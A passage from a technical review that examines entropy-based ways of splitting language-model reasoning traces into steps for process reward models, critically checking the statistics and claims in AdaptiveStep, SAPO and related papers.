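Liu and colleagues report that 80% of the low-confidence tokens in Python solutions are in comments, although comments make up only 19% of all tokens. Comments would then be overrepresented by a factor of about 4. In their table, however, comments are 73.85% of the tokens and 19.98% of the lines. With that token share, the factor is only 1.08. The 19% in the text may be the share of lines.

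But the table is hard to believe. It lists 17 million tokens, 319,000 comment lines and 1.28 million lines of code. Its token shares imply that the average comment line has 39 tokens and the average line of code has fewer than four, which is too short even for a simple loop header. If someone swapped the two token shares by mistake, the averages would be 14 and 10, which are much more plausible. Comments would then have 26% of the tokens and a ratio of about 3. Comments probably do get more than their share of boundaries, but the published numbers aren't enough to tell how much more.

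Liu and colleagues classify 91% of the low-confidence comments as plans for the lines that follow and 9% as explanations of earlier lines. They conclude that the policy is less confident when it plans than when it writes code. That would support splitting steps by confidence, since a plan concerns content rather than wording. But they don't report the share of plans among all comments, and programmers usually put a comment above the code it describes. If about 90% of all comments are plans, random cuts that land in comments would give about the same share.

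In the code data, newlines again make up a larger share of the boundaries (11.79%) than of the tokens (6.99%). The two percentages seem to cover different text, because the token count matches the whole dataset, including comments, while the boundary count matches the code alone.

Space characters distort the comparison further. They make up 77.58% of the tokens but only 1.60% of the boundaries, which makes almost everything else look over-represented. Without the spaces, newlines are 31% of the remaining tokens and 12% of the remaining boundaries, so their ratio drops from 1.7 to 0.4. The ratio for the keywords "for" and "while" drops from 2.8 to 0.6, and for "if", "elif" and "else" from 5.5 to 1.2. Of the listed categories, only Boolean operators such as "and" stay well above 1, at 2.8. Almost two-thirds of the boundaries in code fall outside the listed categories, and many of these may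 be variable names.

### Whether models are unsure of numbers

AdaptiveStep's counts suggest that policies are often unsure inside formulas, but Wang, Yu and colleagues found some of the lowest entropies in parts of mathematical expressions. Candussio, Scalena and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, also report low entropy for numerals in mathematical traces. They studied six models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, and attribute the low entropy to the model having only ten digits to choose from where the context calls for a number.

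Both findings can be true, because a category can have low average entropy and still contain many of the least confident tokens. In the Mistral data, eight out of nine formula tokens are above AdaptiveStep's threshold. The policies also differ in strength. The Mistral-based policy solves 25.0% of a 500-problem sample of MATH when it always takes its top candidate, and the Llama-based one solves 38.8%. Models this weak probably have low confidence in calculations that a newer reasoning model can do easily. If so, a stronger policy would have fewer boundaries inside formulas and a larger share of them on words.

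Candussio and colleagues also tested whether entropy identifies the important parts of a trace. They gave the model back only some of the trace's sentences and asked it to answer at once. On the 2025 AIME, keeping the sentences with the highest average entropy preserved less of the full trace's accuracy than keeping random ones for all six models, by 6 to 8 percentage points when averaged over different amounts of deleted text. Keeping low-entropy sentences gave no reliable advantage over random ones either.

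This test has only limited bearing on step boundaries. A sentence in which the policy chooses a method may be crucial when it is written but no longer needed once the trace contains the result. The test may also reward copying. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, ran similar experiments and found that the answer often appears in a trace before the end. When they deleted these statements of the answer and the final sentence, a small reasoning model's accuracy on GSM8K with the rest of the trace fell from 75.5% to 41.2%. They point out that earlier evaluations, including Candussio and colleagues', did not remove restated answers.

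### Splitting entropy into three parts

Papamichalis and Ruane mainly aim to separate uncertainty about connectives from uncertainty about content. They divide the vocabulary into two sets. The first, which they call the scaffold, contains 71 connectives and similar words, such as "so", "wait" and "however", along with punctuation, whitespace and other formatting. Everything else counts as content, including numbers and mathematical operators.

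Let $s$ be the total probability of the scaffold tokens at some position. Each scaffold token $v$ has a share $p_S(v) = p(v)/s$ of that probability, and each content token has a share $p_C(v) = p(v)/(1-s)$ of the rest. The entropies of these two distributions are $H_S$ and $H_C$.

To split the full entropy, start with the scaffold tokens. Since $p(v) = s\,p_S(v)$, the logarithm of $p(v)$ is $\log s + \log p_S(v)$, and their contribution is

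$$-\sum_{v \in S} p(v)\log p(v) = -s\log s + s\,H_S$$

The content tokens contribute $-(1-s)\log(1-s) + (1-s)\,H_C$ in the same way. Adding the two gives

$$H = \underbrace{-s\log s-(1-s)\log(1-s)}_{\text{scaffold or content?}} + \underbrace{s\,H_S}_{\text{which scaffold token?}} + \underbrace{(1-s)\,H_C}_{\text{which content?}}$$

This identity holds exactly for any way of dividing the vocabulary. It separates the two earlier cases that both had an entropy of 1.21 nats. The entropy is all in the content term when the policy chooses between ways to continue "x =", and all in the scaffold term when it chooses between "so", "thus", "hence" and "then".

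Papamichalis and Ruane construct an example with two positions, one between two thoughts and one in the middle of a calculation. All values are in nats:

| Position | Scaffold or content? | Which scaffold token? | Which content? | Total $H$ | Content entropy $H_C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between two thoughts | 0.693 | 0.805 | 0.042 | 1.540 | 0.083 |
| Mid-calculation | 0.098 | 0.033 | 1.316 | 1.447 | 1.343 |

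At the first position, the policy is equally likely to write a connective or to continue without one. About five connectives are equally plausible, but if the policy continues without one, a single continuation is almost certain. At the second position, the policy will almost certainly write content, but the probability is spread over the equivalent of about four equally likely options.

The first position has higher raw entropy than the second, but its content entropy is 0.08 nats, compared with 1.34 for the second. A rule that cuts at the highest-entropy tokens of a trace would therefore select the gap between thoughts before it selected the calculation. A fixed raw-entropy threshold of 1.0 nats would cut at both.

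### How much of the uncertainty concerns connectives

To see how often this matters, Papamichalis and Ruane took the 20% of positions with the highest raw entropy. They call a position scaffold-driven if the first two terms of the identity add up to more than the content term. Most of their measurements come from models that read the reference solutions of GSM8K and predicted each next token. The share of scaffold-driven positions was

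- 0 to 3% for GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of language models;
- 19 to 24% for general, code and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5;
- 26 to 41% for models with extra mathematical training, including one that learned from the traces of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model.

The last model, R1-Distill-1.5B, had the highest share (41.4%). Its parent, which had the mathematical training but had not learned from R1's traces, had a share of 27.6%.

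The ordering mostly disappears when models write their own traces, which is the case that matters more for step boundaries. On GSM8K, the share of high-entropy positions that mainly reflect uncertainty about connectives or formatting was 35.3% for the general Qwen2.5-1.5B, 32.9% for its instruction-tuned version, and 34.6% for R1-Distill-1.5B. On MATH problems, R1-Distill-1.5B had a share of 38.7%. The share was therefore about a third with or without special training in mathematics.

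The other two-thirds may also be in the wrong place. When R1-Distill-1.5B wrote its own GSM8K solutions, only 57% of the top 20% of tokens by raw entropy were also in the top 20% by content entropy. Switching a rule from one measure to the other would move about 43% of its boundaries.

Papamichalis and Ruane write that Wang, Yu and colleagues found forking tokens to be overwhelmingly connectives. Their own counts don't support this for the smaller models they tested. In R1-Distill-1.5B's GSM8K solutions, 31.8% of the tokens emitted at high-entropy positions were in the scaffold set, which includes both connectives and punctuation. The average probability of a scaffold token over all positions was 0.28, so the ratio is only about 1.1. The ratio might be higher for connectives alone, because punctuation is usually predictable.

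These figures all depend on which words count as scaffold. The default list leaves out "the", "of", "is" and other function words, so uncertainty between "is" and "equals" counts as content. When Papamichalis and Ruane used a wider list that includes 81 function words, the content term fell from 62% to 31% of the average entropy in R1-Distill-1.5B's own GSM8K solutions. The wider list may treat some content as wording, since a preposition can change the meaning of a sentence, but the default list probably understates how much of the uncertainty is about wording.

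The models also have no more than 3 billion parameters, and the problems come only from GSM8K and MATH. The results may not carry over to larger models, which could predict calculations, connectives or both with higher confidence.

Papamichalis and Ruane cite *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Haozhe Wang and colleagues, for a warning that most high-entropy tokens are not planning tokens. If that holds generally, a rule that cuts at every high-entropy token will put many boundaries where the model isn't choosing a strategy.

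### What a connective predicts about the next words

Connectives can still matter, since "but" may introduce an objection where "so" would have introduced a conclusion. Papamichalis and Ruane give an extreme example, in which a policy writes "Wait" or "So" with equal probability, then always answers *a* after "Wait" and *b* after "So". The content entropy is always zero because the policy is certain of the answer once it has written the connective. The choice of connective is the only decision in the trace, and a rule that ignored connectives would miss it.

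They tested for this effect in R1-Distill-1.5B by replacing the connective with alternatives and comparing the first content token that followed. On average, knowing the connective reduced uncertainty about that token by 0.81 nats (interval 0.76 to 0.85). Learning the result of a fair coin toss removes 0.69 nats of uncertainty, so the connectives in this model are not interchangeable.

The size of the effect is less certain. The same paper reports an average entropy of 0.60 nats for the next content token at scaffold positions, which is less than the uncertainty the connective supposedly removes. The two averages may cover different positions or weight them differently.

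Grammar may also explain some of the effect. Everything outside the scaffold set counts as content, so the next content token can be a word like "the" or "we". "Because" and "therefore" tend to lead to different next words even when the argument is the same. The 0.81 nats therefore show that the choice of connective affects what the model writes next, which is a weaker finding than an effect on the answer.

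## When an uncertain token changes the chance of a correct answer

When the policy is unsure which token to choose, its choice may change $V$, the chance that it reaches the right answer, by a lot or not at all.

Suppose the policy gives probability $p(x)$ to candidate $x$, and let $V_x$ be the value after that candidate. The value before the draw is the average

$$V = \sum_x p(x)\,V_x$$

so possible gains and losses cancel out, and the expected change is zero at every token. What matters is how widely the $V_x$ are spread. If every candidate leads to the same value, the draw makes no difference, however unsure the policy was.

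### The limit that entropy sets

Let $R$ be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The mutual information between the next token $X$ and $R$ measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(X;R) = H(X) - H(X \mid R)$$

Here $H(X)$ is the token entropy, and $H(X \mid R)$ is the average entropy left once we know whether the answer will be right. Since $H(X \mid R)$ cannot be negative, the information cannot exceed the token entropy. In *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive this bound for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and stress that high entropy is necessary but not sufficient for a token to matter.

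A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, turns the bound into a limit on changes in $V$:

$$\sum_x p(x)\,(V_x - V)^2 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,I(X;R) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,H(X)$$

At an entropy of 0.01 nats, the typical change (root mean square) is therefore at most 0.07. About half the tokens in the sample from Wang, Yu and colleagues had lower entropy than that. At 0.69 nats, the formula's limit is 0.59, which is no restriction because the typical change cannot exceed 0.5 for values between 0 and 1.

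The limit applies to the average over draws, so a rare large change is still possible. At a low-entropy position, a token with probability 0.02 can ruin a solution, as in the shirt problem.

A token also cannot carry more information about correctness than the uncertainty that remains about it. That uncertainty is 0.69 nats when $V$ is 0.5 and 0.10 nats when $V$ is 0.98. Over a whole trace, the information from successive tokens adds up to the uncertainty at the start, which is at most 0.69 nats however long the trace is.

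An answer is either right or wrong, so the tokens in a trace can carry at most 0.69 nats of information about which it is. Their total entropy has no such limit. In the sample from Wang, Yu and colleagues, a fifth of the tokens had an entropy above 0.672 nats, so the average was at least 0.13 nats. At that average, 1,000 tokens have a total entropy of at least 134 nats, of which at most about 0.5% can be information about whether the answer is right.

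Changes in $V$ are limited in a similar way. The expected change at each token is zero whatever came before, so changes at different tokens are uncorrelated, and their expected squares add up to the expected square of the overall change. Since $V$ starts at $V_0$ and ends at 0 or 1, this sum is $V_0(1-V_0)$, which is at most 0.25. A trace can therefore contain, on average, at most about six changes of 0.2 or more (0.25 divided by 0.04).

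In a 1,000-token trace, AdaptiveStep's 2% quota produces about 20 boundaries and SAPO's 30% quota produces 300. The budget allows up to 100 changes of 0.05 each but fewer larger ones, so the great majority of SAPO's boundaries cannot mark a large change.

To look for a practical consequence of the entropy bound, He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only some of its tokens. When they used only correct solutions, training on tokens with below-average entropy took about 5.5 times as many steps to reach the same accuracy on the 2024 AIME as training on the others. This fits the bound, but another possible explanation is that near-certain tokens would change the policy little even if they mattered, because their analysis shows that the push a token receives in training is proportional to one minus its probability.

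### Synonyms, quantities and a wrong product

Three made-up cases show what the bound leaves open:

- **Synonyms.** The policy chooses evenly between "so" and "thus", and $V$ is 0.6 after either word.
- **Quantities.** It chooses evenly between multiplying by 24 and by 600. $V$ is 0.9 after the right number and 0.1 after the wrong one.
- **A wrong product.** It computes 17 × 24 and gives 0.98 to the wrong result, 418, and 0.02 to the right one, 408. $V$ is 0.05 after 418 and 0.9 after 408.

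If each word or number is a single token, the cases compare as follows:

| Case | Entropy (nats) | $V$ before | $V$ after | Information about correctness (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Quantities | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.90 or 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Wrong product | 0.10 | 0.067 | 0.05 (418) or 0.90 (408) | 0.04 |

No rule that uses only the probabilities at that position can distinguish the synonyms from the quantities, because in both cases the emitted token and the top candidate have a probability of 0.5 and the entropy is the same. But the choice of quantity raises or lowers $V$ by 0.4 and resolves just over half of the uncertainty about the answer, while the choice of synonym resolves none of it.

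A boundary at a synonym can also do harm when the values are estimated from rollouts. With eight rollouts before the word and eight after it, the estimated change has a standard deviation of 0.24 even though the true change is zero, so the step could easily receive a credit or penalty of 0.2 by chance.

RREDCoT's merging rule, which Ielanskyi and colleagues designed with synonyms in mind, also does not distinguish the two cases. An even choice between "so" and "thus" contributes 0.69 nats to a line, the same as an even choice between 24 and 600, so the rule is equally likely to keep either line.

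Separating connectives from content, as Papamichalis and Ruane do, would distinguish these two lines, but it would not help with synonyms outside the list of connectives, such as "total" and "sum".

### Errors that the policy makes with confidence

When the policy writes the wrong product, 418, $V$ falls only from 0.067 to 0.05. The token's probability is far above the thresholds in AdaptiveStep and SPO, so neither method treats it as uncertain. Even with a boundary on each side of the token, $V$ would barely drop across that step.

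This happens because a change in $V$ measures how a step compares with what the policy usually writes at that point, not whether the step is correct. If the policy nearly always makes a certain mistake, $V$ is low before the mistake occurs. For example, if every route to the answer goes through 17 × 24, $V$ is already about 0.067 at the question. The correct setup lines then leave $V$ unchanged, and the wrong product barely changes it. The only large change is a gain of 0.83 on the rare trace where the policy writes 408. A person marking the steps, as in the data from Lightman and colleagues, would accept the setup and reject the wrong product.

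The blind spot matters less for choosing between finished solutions than for finding the mistake in a given solution, where the change in $V$ is of little use. A PRM that predicted $V$ perfectly would give 0.05 to a solution with 418 and 0.9 to one with 408, so it could pick out the one with 408. But the chance that at least one of eight samples contains 408 is only 15%.

Rollouts from a stronger model could reveal the mistake. If that model nearly always computes 408, its $V$ might be 0.9 before the product and much lower after 418, unless it corrects the error. The step boundaries would still depend on the original policy's confidence. In AdaptiveStep, the next boundary could come 50 tokens later, so the drop in $V$ would be assigned to a long step, whereas splitting at newlines would end the step at the end of the line.

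The maple-tree mistake mentioned earlier comes from a worked example by Guo and colleagues that contains several of these situations. Gloria has $150 and wants to buy a cabin for $129,000. To raise the money, she plans to sell 20 cypress trees at $100 each, 24 maples at $300 and 600 pines at $200. The policy calculates the value of the maples as 600 × $300 instead of 24 × $300. Confidence-based cutting is meant to find tokens like the uncertain 6 here. Guo and colleagues point out that a 2 in its place might have made the step correct.

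The next line values the pines at 24 × $200. This is also wrong, but every token in the line has a probability of at least 0.9. Guo and colleagues cite the line as one where rollouts would be wasted, and they don't mention the error. They are probably right that $V$ hardly changes there. Once the policy has assigned 600 to the maples, the final answer will almost certainly be wrong, and 24 is the obvious number left for the pines. A score based on the change in $V$ would therefore be close to zero for this line, even though the line is plainly wrong.

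In the last line, the policy subtracts Gloria's $150 instead of the price of the cabin, and it had low confidence in the digit 5. Guo and colleagues count this as another turning point. But the total from which it subtracts was already wrong, so a different digit could hardly have led to the right answer. $V$ therefore probably barely changed, despite the mistake and the low confidence. Guo and colleagues report no rollouts for this trace, so these values are inferences from the text.

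Most of the evidence consists of averages, which make it hard to tell how common confident errors are. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) reports that correct answers consistently had lower entropy than incorrect ones on tasks with a fixed set of possible answers. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) also found, in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, that wrong solutions had higher average entropy early in reinforcement learning.

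*AlphaDiana* (2026) reports a more mixed pattern for Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT on MMMU-Pro, a set of questions that combine text and images. When the model answered directly or used an agent program called OpenCode, the wrong runs included a long tail with low average entropy. With another agent program, ZeroClaw, wrong runs had higher average entropy than correct ones. Low average entropy is therefore a poor sign of correctness in some setups. A run with low average entropy can still contain an uncertain token at the decisive mistake, so the model wasn't necessarily confident when it made these errors.

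### Jumps in a critic's estimates

Gao and colleagues tested the link between entropy and $V$ across many tokens to support the way SAPO places its boundaries. They used a critic, which is a model that learns to predict $V$ from the text so far. For each token, they took the absolute change in the critic's estimate and classified the large changes as jumps. They then computed a ratio called the lift:

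$$\text{lift} = \frac{P(\text{jump} \mid \text{high entropy})}{P(\text{jump})}$$

A lift of 2 means that jumps are twice as common at high-entropy tokens as at tokens in general. The lift they measured rose as they raised the entropy cut-off, and it was above 1 for the tokens with the highest entropy. Their appendix also reports larger average changes at high-entropy tokens than at all tokens.

This supports the idea behind the method, but a lift above 1 is easy to reach. The entropy bound already implies that large changes in the true $V$ are rare at near-certain tokens, so they must be more common than average at other tokens. The lift also doesn't show what share of high-entropy tokens have jumps. If 1% of all tokens had jumps and the lift were 3, 97% of high-entropy tokens would still have none.

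Gao and colleagues also found that the lift increased during training, though only weakly (a Spearman rank correlation of 0.15). They conclude that decision points become more concentrated in high-entropy regions as training proceeds. But they froze the policy for this measurement to get accurate value estimates, so its entropies and true values didn't change. The increase more likely comes from the critic, whose estimates may have become more accurate.

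A critic's estimate can jump when the true $V$ does not. Suppose the policy makes a mistake that lowers its chance of success, but the critic's estimate stays the same. Three lines later, the policy writes "wait". The estimate may then drop sharply because traces with "wait" fail more often in the critic's training data. Jumps like this would make connectives seem to affect the chance of a correct answer more than they do.

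SAPO's critic training adds a risk of circularity. The critic is trained only on its predictions at segment boundaries, which are the high-entropy tokens. If Gao and colleagues used such a critic to measure the lift, it had no direct training at other positions, and a mismatch between a trained position and an untrained neighbour could look like a jump in $V$. Guo and colleagues avoid critics, citing earlier experiments in which critics predicted $V$ poorly for language models. Rollouts from a random sample of tokens, both high- and low-entropy, would be a cleaner test.

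The appendix also argues that imperfect segments still help, because averaging over the tokens in a segment makes the critic's training target less noisy. With $n$ tokens in a segment, the variance would fall by a factor of $n$ if the tokens' targets were nearly independent. In SAPO, the targets all depend on the same final reward, so the real reduction is probably much smaller. Segments that end at newlines would also benefit from this averaging.

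### Replacing single tokens

Deng and colleagues measured the effect of individual tokens with rollouts instead of a critic:

1. Take a token from a finished solution.
2. Replace it with the most probable alternative at that position.
3. Sample several continuations from the original version and several from the altered one.
4. Subtract the accuracy of the altered version from that of the original.

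The result estimates how much $V$ differs between two candidates, which is the spread that a useful boundary needs.

In this test, replacing high-entropy tokens in the first fifth of a solution changed accuracy significantly, but replacing those in the last fifth had very little effect. Average entropy was high at both ends of a solution, so a rule that splits at high-entropy tokens would place many boundaries near the end, where the choice of token rarely affects whether the answer is correct.

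A likely reason is that the outcome is mostly settled by then. When $V$ is close to 0 or 1, little uncertainty about correctness remains for a token to resolve, however high its entropy. Deng and colleagues also found smaller effects in solutions to which the policy assigned a high overall probability, so tokens with the same entropy can have different effects in different traces.

The tokens with the largest effect on accuracy were not the best ones to emphasise in training. Deng and colleagues strengthened the reward signal for either early or late tokens, and emphasising late tokens gave better results. This doesn't contradict their replacement test, but it means that knowing which tokens change $V$ most isn't enough to decide which ones to emphasise in training.

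In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) examined every token of a trace. They had GPT-3.5 write an answer by choosing its most likely token at each position. At every position, they tried up to ten candidate tokens with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 completions from each. They used a statistical model to look for positions where the distribution of final answers changed abruptly. This took about a million tokens per trace, so they analysed only about 30 questions for most tasks.

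They found at least one abrupt change in 27% of the traces for GSM8K and 43% of those for MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. In one MMLU physics question, the policy set up an equation whose solution was 8.9, the correct answer, but then wrote 9.8. For the first digit, it had given "9" a probability of 54% and "8" a probability of 29%. The answers from the rollouts varied until that digit and then settled almost entirely on the wrong answer, so a step boundary there would isolate the mistake.

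In another trace, the policy had to identify an actress from her date of birth. The most common final answer was the right one, Robin Tunney, until the policy wrote "Mia" as the first name in its opening step. After that, nearly all completions ended with Mia Sara.

Other changes occurred at tokens that seem unimportant. In a GSM8K problem about electricity use, the most common final answer was $3,528 when the policy wrote an opening bracket after "weekly consumption" and $504 when it wrote "by" instead. EDU-PRM never branches at opening brackets, so it could miss changes like this one.

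But the correct answer to that problem was 21. The choice of bracket switched the policy between two wrong answers, so it probably changed $V$ very little. A PRM's labels depend on whether the answer is right, but Bigelow and colleagues measure changes in the answer, so their percentages may overstate how often a single token changes $V$ abruptly.

Their data also suggest that much of the risk is spread over many tokens. They estimated the chance of sampling a whole trace without drawing a token that leads to a very different distribution of answers, which averaged only 0.18 for GSM8K. In most traces, this chance declined gradually over many positions, with sharp drops at only a few tokens. A rule that cuts at the few least confident tokens would miss this gradual risk. SPO's rule, which gives each step the same number of moderately uncertain tokens, is better suited to it.

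### Replacing whole sentences

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled sentences instead of tokens. They chose ten difficult mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each. Traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. For each sentence, they sampled 100 continuations starting just before it and 100 starting just after it, then compared the final answers.

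Sampling from just before a sentence often produces the same sentence in other words, and such a sample provides little evidence of whether the sentence mattered. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only the samples whose new sentence differed enough in meaning, as judged by a separate model that represents sentences as vectors. This filter handles synonyms more directly than an entropy rule can, but it requires many rollouts.

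Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or went back on an earlier idea had the largest effects on the final answer, while those that recalled facts or carried out calculations had smaller ones. When Bogdan and colleagues instead interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer at once, calculations changed the answer most. Their explanation is that a calculation may supply a result the answer needs, but earlier sentences had already made that calculation very likely.

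Methods that score a step's progress from an immediate answer, such as PACR, will tend to credit the calculation, while rollouts will tend to credit the plan that led to it. This is because $V$ already includes the expected effect of work that the policy is likely to do later.

The findings also give some support for placing boundaries at connectives. A sentence that retracts an earlier idea often opens with "wait", so a boundary at that word may mark a real change of direction. But Bogdan and colleagues studied only 20 traces in their main experiment, all on problems where the model's success was far from certain. They also grouped sentences by function, not by entropy, so their results don't show how often an uncertain "wait" leads to a different answer.

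Removing an idea from one position may also have little effect because the model can regenerate it later. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that reasoning models often do this after researchers remove the sentence that first contained the idea. To measure an idea's full effect, the study compares traces in which it never appears. $V$ does not measure this full effect, because the policy can return to the idea during rollouts. A step can therefore have a contribution close to zero even when it contains an idea the solution needs.

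## Training a process reward model on low-confidence steps: AdaptiveStep

Liu and colleagues designed AdaptiveStep to train PRMs, so their experiments are the closest thing to a direct test of whether a PRM learns more from low-confidence boundaries than from newlines. For mathematics, they proceeded as follows:

1. Fine-tune Mistral 7B on MetaMathQA, a collection of worked solutions, to obtain the policy.
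2. Sample 30 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K and MATH, and split them with the 2% rule described earlier.
3. Have the same policy write eight rollouts from each boundary, and give each step a hard label.
4. Train a PRM to predict the labels.

The training data contain 388,403 solutions with an average of 4.9 steps each, or about 1.9 million labels. Steps average 36 tokens, rather than the 50 that the 2% quota alone would give, because the end of each solution also counts as a boundary. Liu and colleagues trained two PRMs on these data, ASPRM-L from Llama 3.1 8B and ASPRM-M from Mistral 7B.

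For programming, the policy was a DeepSeek-Coder model fine-tuned on solutions to 1,745 LeetCode problems. A completion counted as correct if it passed all the test cases. The resulting 49,000 samples trained a third PRM, ASPRM-D.

About one label in five is for the end of a finished solution, where nothing remains to be completed. These labels only indicate whether the answer is right, which is the same information an outcome reward model (ORM) learns from.

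### What a hard label keeps

Let $y_k$ be the hard label of step $k$ and $s_k$ the PRM's score for it. Training minimises the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k \big[\,y_k \log s_k + (1-y_k)\log(1-s_k)\,\big]$$

For prefixes with the same $V$, the score that minimises the expected loss is the probability of a positive label. A PRM that fitted its data perfectly would therefore output $1-(1-V)^8$ instead of $V$:

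| $V$ | Ideal score with eight rollouts |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 0.10 | 0.57 |
| 0.30 | 0.94 |
| 0.50 | 0.996 |
| 0.90 | above 0.9999 |

When $V$ falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the ideal score drops by only 0.06, but a further fall to 0.05 lowers it by 0.6. The hard label therefore mostly detects steps after which the policy almost never recovers.

In the earlier example where the policy chooses between two quantities, $V$ is 0.5 before the choice, 0.9 after the right number and 0.1 after the wrong one. The ideal score is already 0.996 before the choice, so the right number barely raises it, to almost 1. After the wrong number, the label is still positive 57% of the time. AdaptiveStep would put a boundary in the right place, but the label would often be the same for both numbers.

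The ideal score still rises with $V$, so a PRM with enough data could learn to rank a prefix at 0.94 below one at 1.00. But only about six in 100 prefixes with $V = 0.3$ have a negative label, and ordinary prediction error could easily hide the difference between the two scores.

Saturation also helps this method. If the policy is choosing between "so" and "thus" and $V$ is 0.6 either way, the hard label is almost certain to be 1 both before and after the word, so a boundary at a choice of wording does little harm.

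*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) independently supports hard labels. It recommends counting a step as correct if any completion succeeds, when rollouts are the only source of labels. It argues that soft labels give many correct steps a target below 1, and that estimates from eight completions are crude. However, *GenPRM* (2025) reports that many steps with at least one successful rollout are wrong, and *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that positive labels are least reliable when few rollouts succeeded.

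*GenPRM* labels a step by dividing the share of rollouts that succeed when started after it by the share that succeed when started before it. *StepWiser* (2025) also tries labels based on the change in value. Such labels would catch the fall from 0.9 to 0.3, but they would make the boundaries AdaptiveStep places at wording choices more harmful, because chance differences between two sets of eight rollouts would affect the label.

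Another option, used in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), is to treat the result as a number of successes out of N trials, which distinguishes one success out of eight from eight out of eight. Liu and colleagues used only hard labels, so their results don't show how much more a PRM could have learned from the same step boundaries.

### Where the cost saving comes from

Liu and colleagues put the cost of their mathematics data at less than 70% of the cost for two released PRMs, Math-Shepherd and ER-PRM. ER-PRM is an entropy-regularised reward model that Zhang, Wang and colleagues published in 2024. The entropy in its name has nothing to do with where steps end. Multiplying the counts that Liu and colleagues published reproduces the claim:

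| Data | Solutions | Steps per solution | Rollouts per step | Total rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveStep | 388,403 | 4.90 | 8 | 15.2 million |
| Math-Shepherd | 444,655 | 6.23 | 8 | 22.2 million |
| ER-PRM | 273,226 | 5.17 | 16 | 22.6 million |

AdaptiveStep used fewer rollouts than ER-PRM only because it ran half as many per step. If ER-PRM had also run eight per step, it would have needed 11.3 million rollouts, fewer than AdaptiveStep.

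The comparison with Math-Shepherd is less clear. AdaptiveStep has 13% fewer solutions and 21% fewer steps per solution, but its steps are about the same length, at 36 tokens against 37. It has fewer steps per solution because its solutions are shorter, at about 177 tokens against 234.

The boundaries may still have saved some rollouts, since the policy behind AdaptiveStep may break lines more often. AdaptiveStep's token counts, which look rounded, imply between six and nine newlines per solution, though some may be consecutive. Cutting the same solutions at every newline could therefore have taken more rollouts. The published numbers are consistent with saving anywhere from none to nearly half of the rollouts.

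Liu and colleagues also say their method is more efficient because one model wrote both the solutions and the rollouts, whereas *Math-Shepherd* used several models to write solutions and another to complete them. Using one model simplifies the pipeline but doesn't reduce the number of rollouts.

The reduction in labels is easier to believe for programming. Liu and colleagues report 5.69 steps per answer against 14.4 lines, or 40% as many, which their conference slides round down to a third. The 14.4 may describe the reference solutions, because their total of 1.6 million lines over 49,000 samples implies about 33 lines per sampled program. If so, AdaptiveStep needed only about a sixth as many labels as a line-by-line split. But a boundary after every sixth line would need about as few labels, and they didn't train a line-based PRM for code, so their results don't show which kind of step works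 better.

### Choosing among finished solutions

For Best-of-N, Liu and colleagues score each solution by its lowest step score and pick the solution with the highest score. Their clearest results use 64 solutions per problem from the Mistral policy, apparently on GSM8K. That policy solves 77.10% of problems with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token.

| PRM | Base model | Right answers |
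|---|---|---|
| ASPRM-L | Llama | 90.45% |
| ER-PRM | Llama | 88.70% |
| Math-Shepherd | Mistral | 86.50% |
| ASPRM-M | Mistral | 85.82% |

The PRM trained with AdaptiveStep scores 1.75 points higher than the other Llama-based PRM, but 0.68 points lower in the same comparison on Mistral. ASPRM-L and ASPRM-M were trained on the same solutions, with the same step boundaries and labels, yet their scores differ by 4.63 points. The base model therefore made a larger difference than any that could be due to segmentation.

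Liu and colleagues tested four combinations of policy and problem set. ASPRM-L was the best PRM in all of them except the Llama policy's solutions to MATH500, the 500-problem sample of MATH. ASPRM-M generally did poorly on MATH500. It was also weak on the Llama policy's GSM8K solutions, and Liu and colleagues attribute that weakness to training data from a single policy.

AdaptiveStep attributes its MATH500 losses to the baselines' training data, which included problems from the MATH test set, though not the 500 used for evaluation. The size of Math-Shepherd's data is consistent with this. It has about 270,000 solutions for MATH and 170,000 for GSM8K, a ratio of 1.6, while the original training sets have about 7,500 problems each. Adding the other 4,500 MATH test problems would also give a ratio of 1.6. So the baselines probably had more competition problems to learn from, and AdaptiveStep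 might have done better with the same set. However, the PRMs' training data also differed in the comparisons AdaptiveStep won, so both the wins and the losses are weaker evidence about the methods themselves.

The code experiment has a better control. Liu and colleagues trained an ORM on the same programs, using only the label at the end, and report that ASPRM-D chose better programs and held up better as the number of candidates grew. The intermediate labels therefore seem to help, but this is weak evidence for placing them at low-confidence points, since labels at the ends of lines might have helped as much. The mathematics experiment has no matching ORM, and ASPRM's score for the end of a solution could account for much of its success in Best-of-N.

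### Choosing tokens during generation

A PRM can also intervene while the policy is writing. Liu and colleagues call this token-level value-guided decoding. Wherever the top candidate's probability is below τ, the PRM chooses among the policy's M most likely tokens, and elsewhere the policy takes its top candidate. The result is a single solution, so the natural comparison is with greedy decoding:

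| Problems | Policy | Greedy | Math-Shepherd | ER-PRM | ASPRM-L | ASPRM-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mistral | 77.10 | 75.66 | 75.13 | 79.53 | 77.33 |
| GSM8K | Llama | 81.80 | 81.73 | 81.58 | 83.47 | 82.56 |
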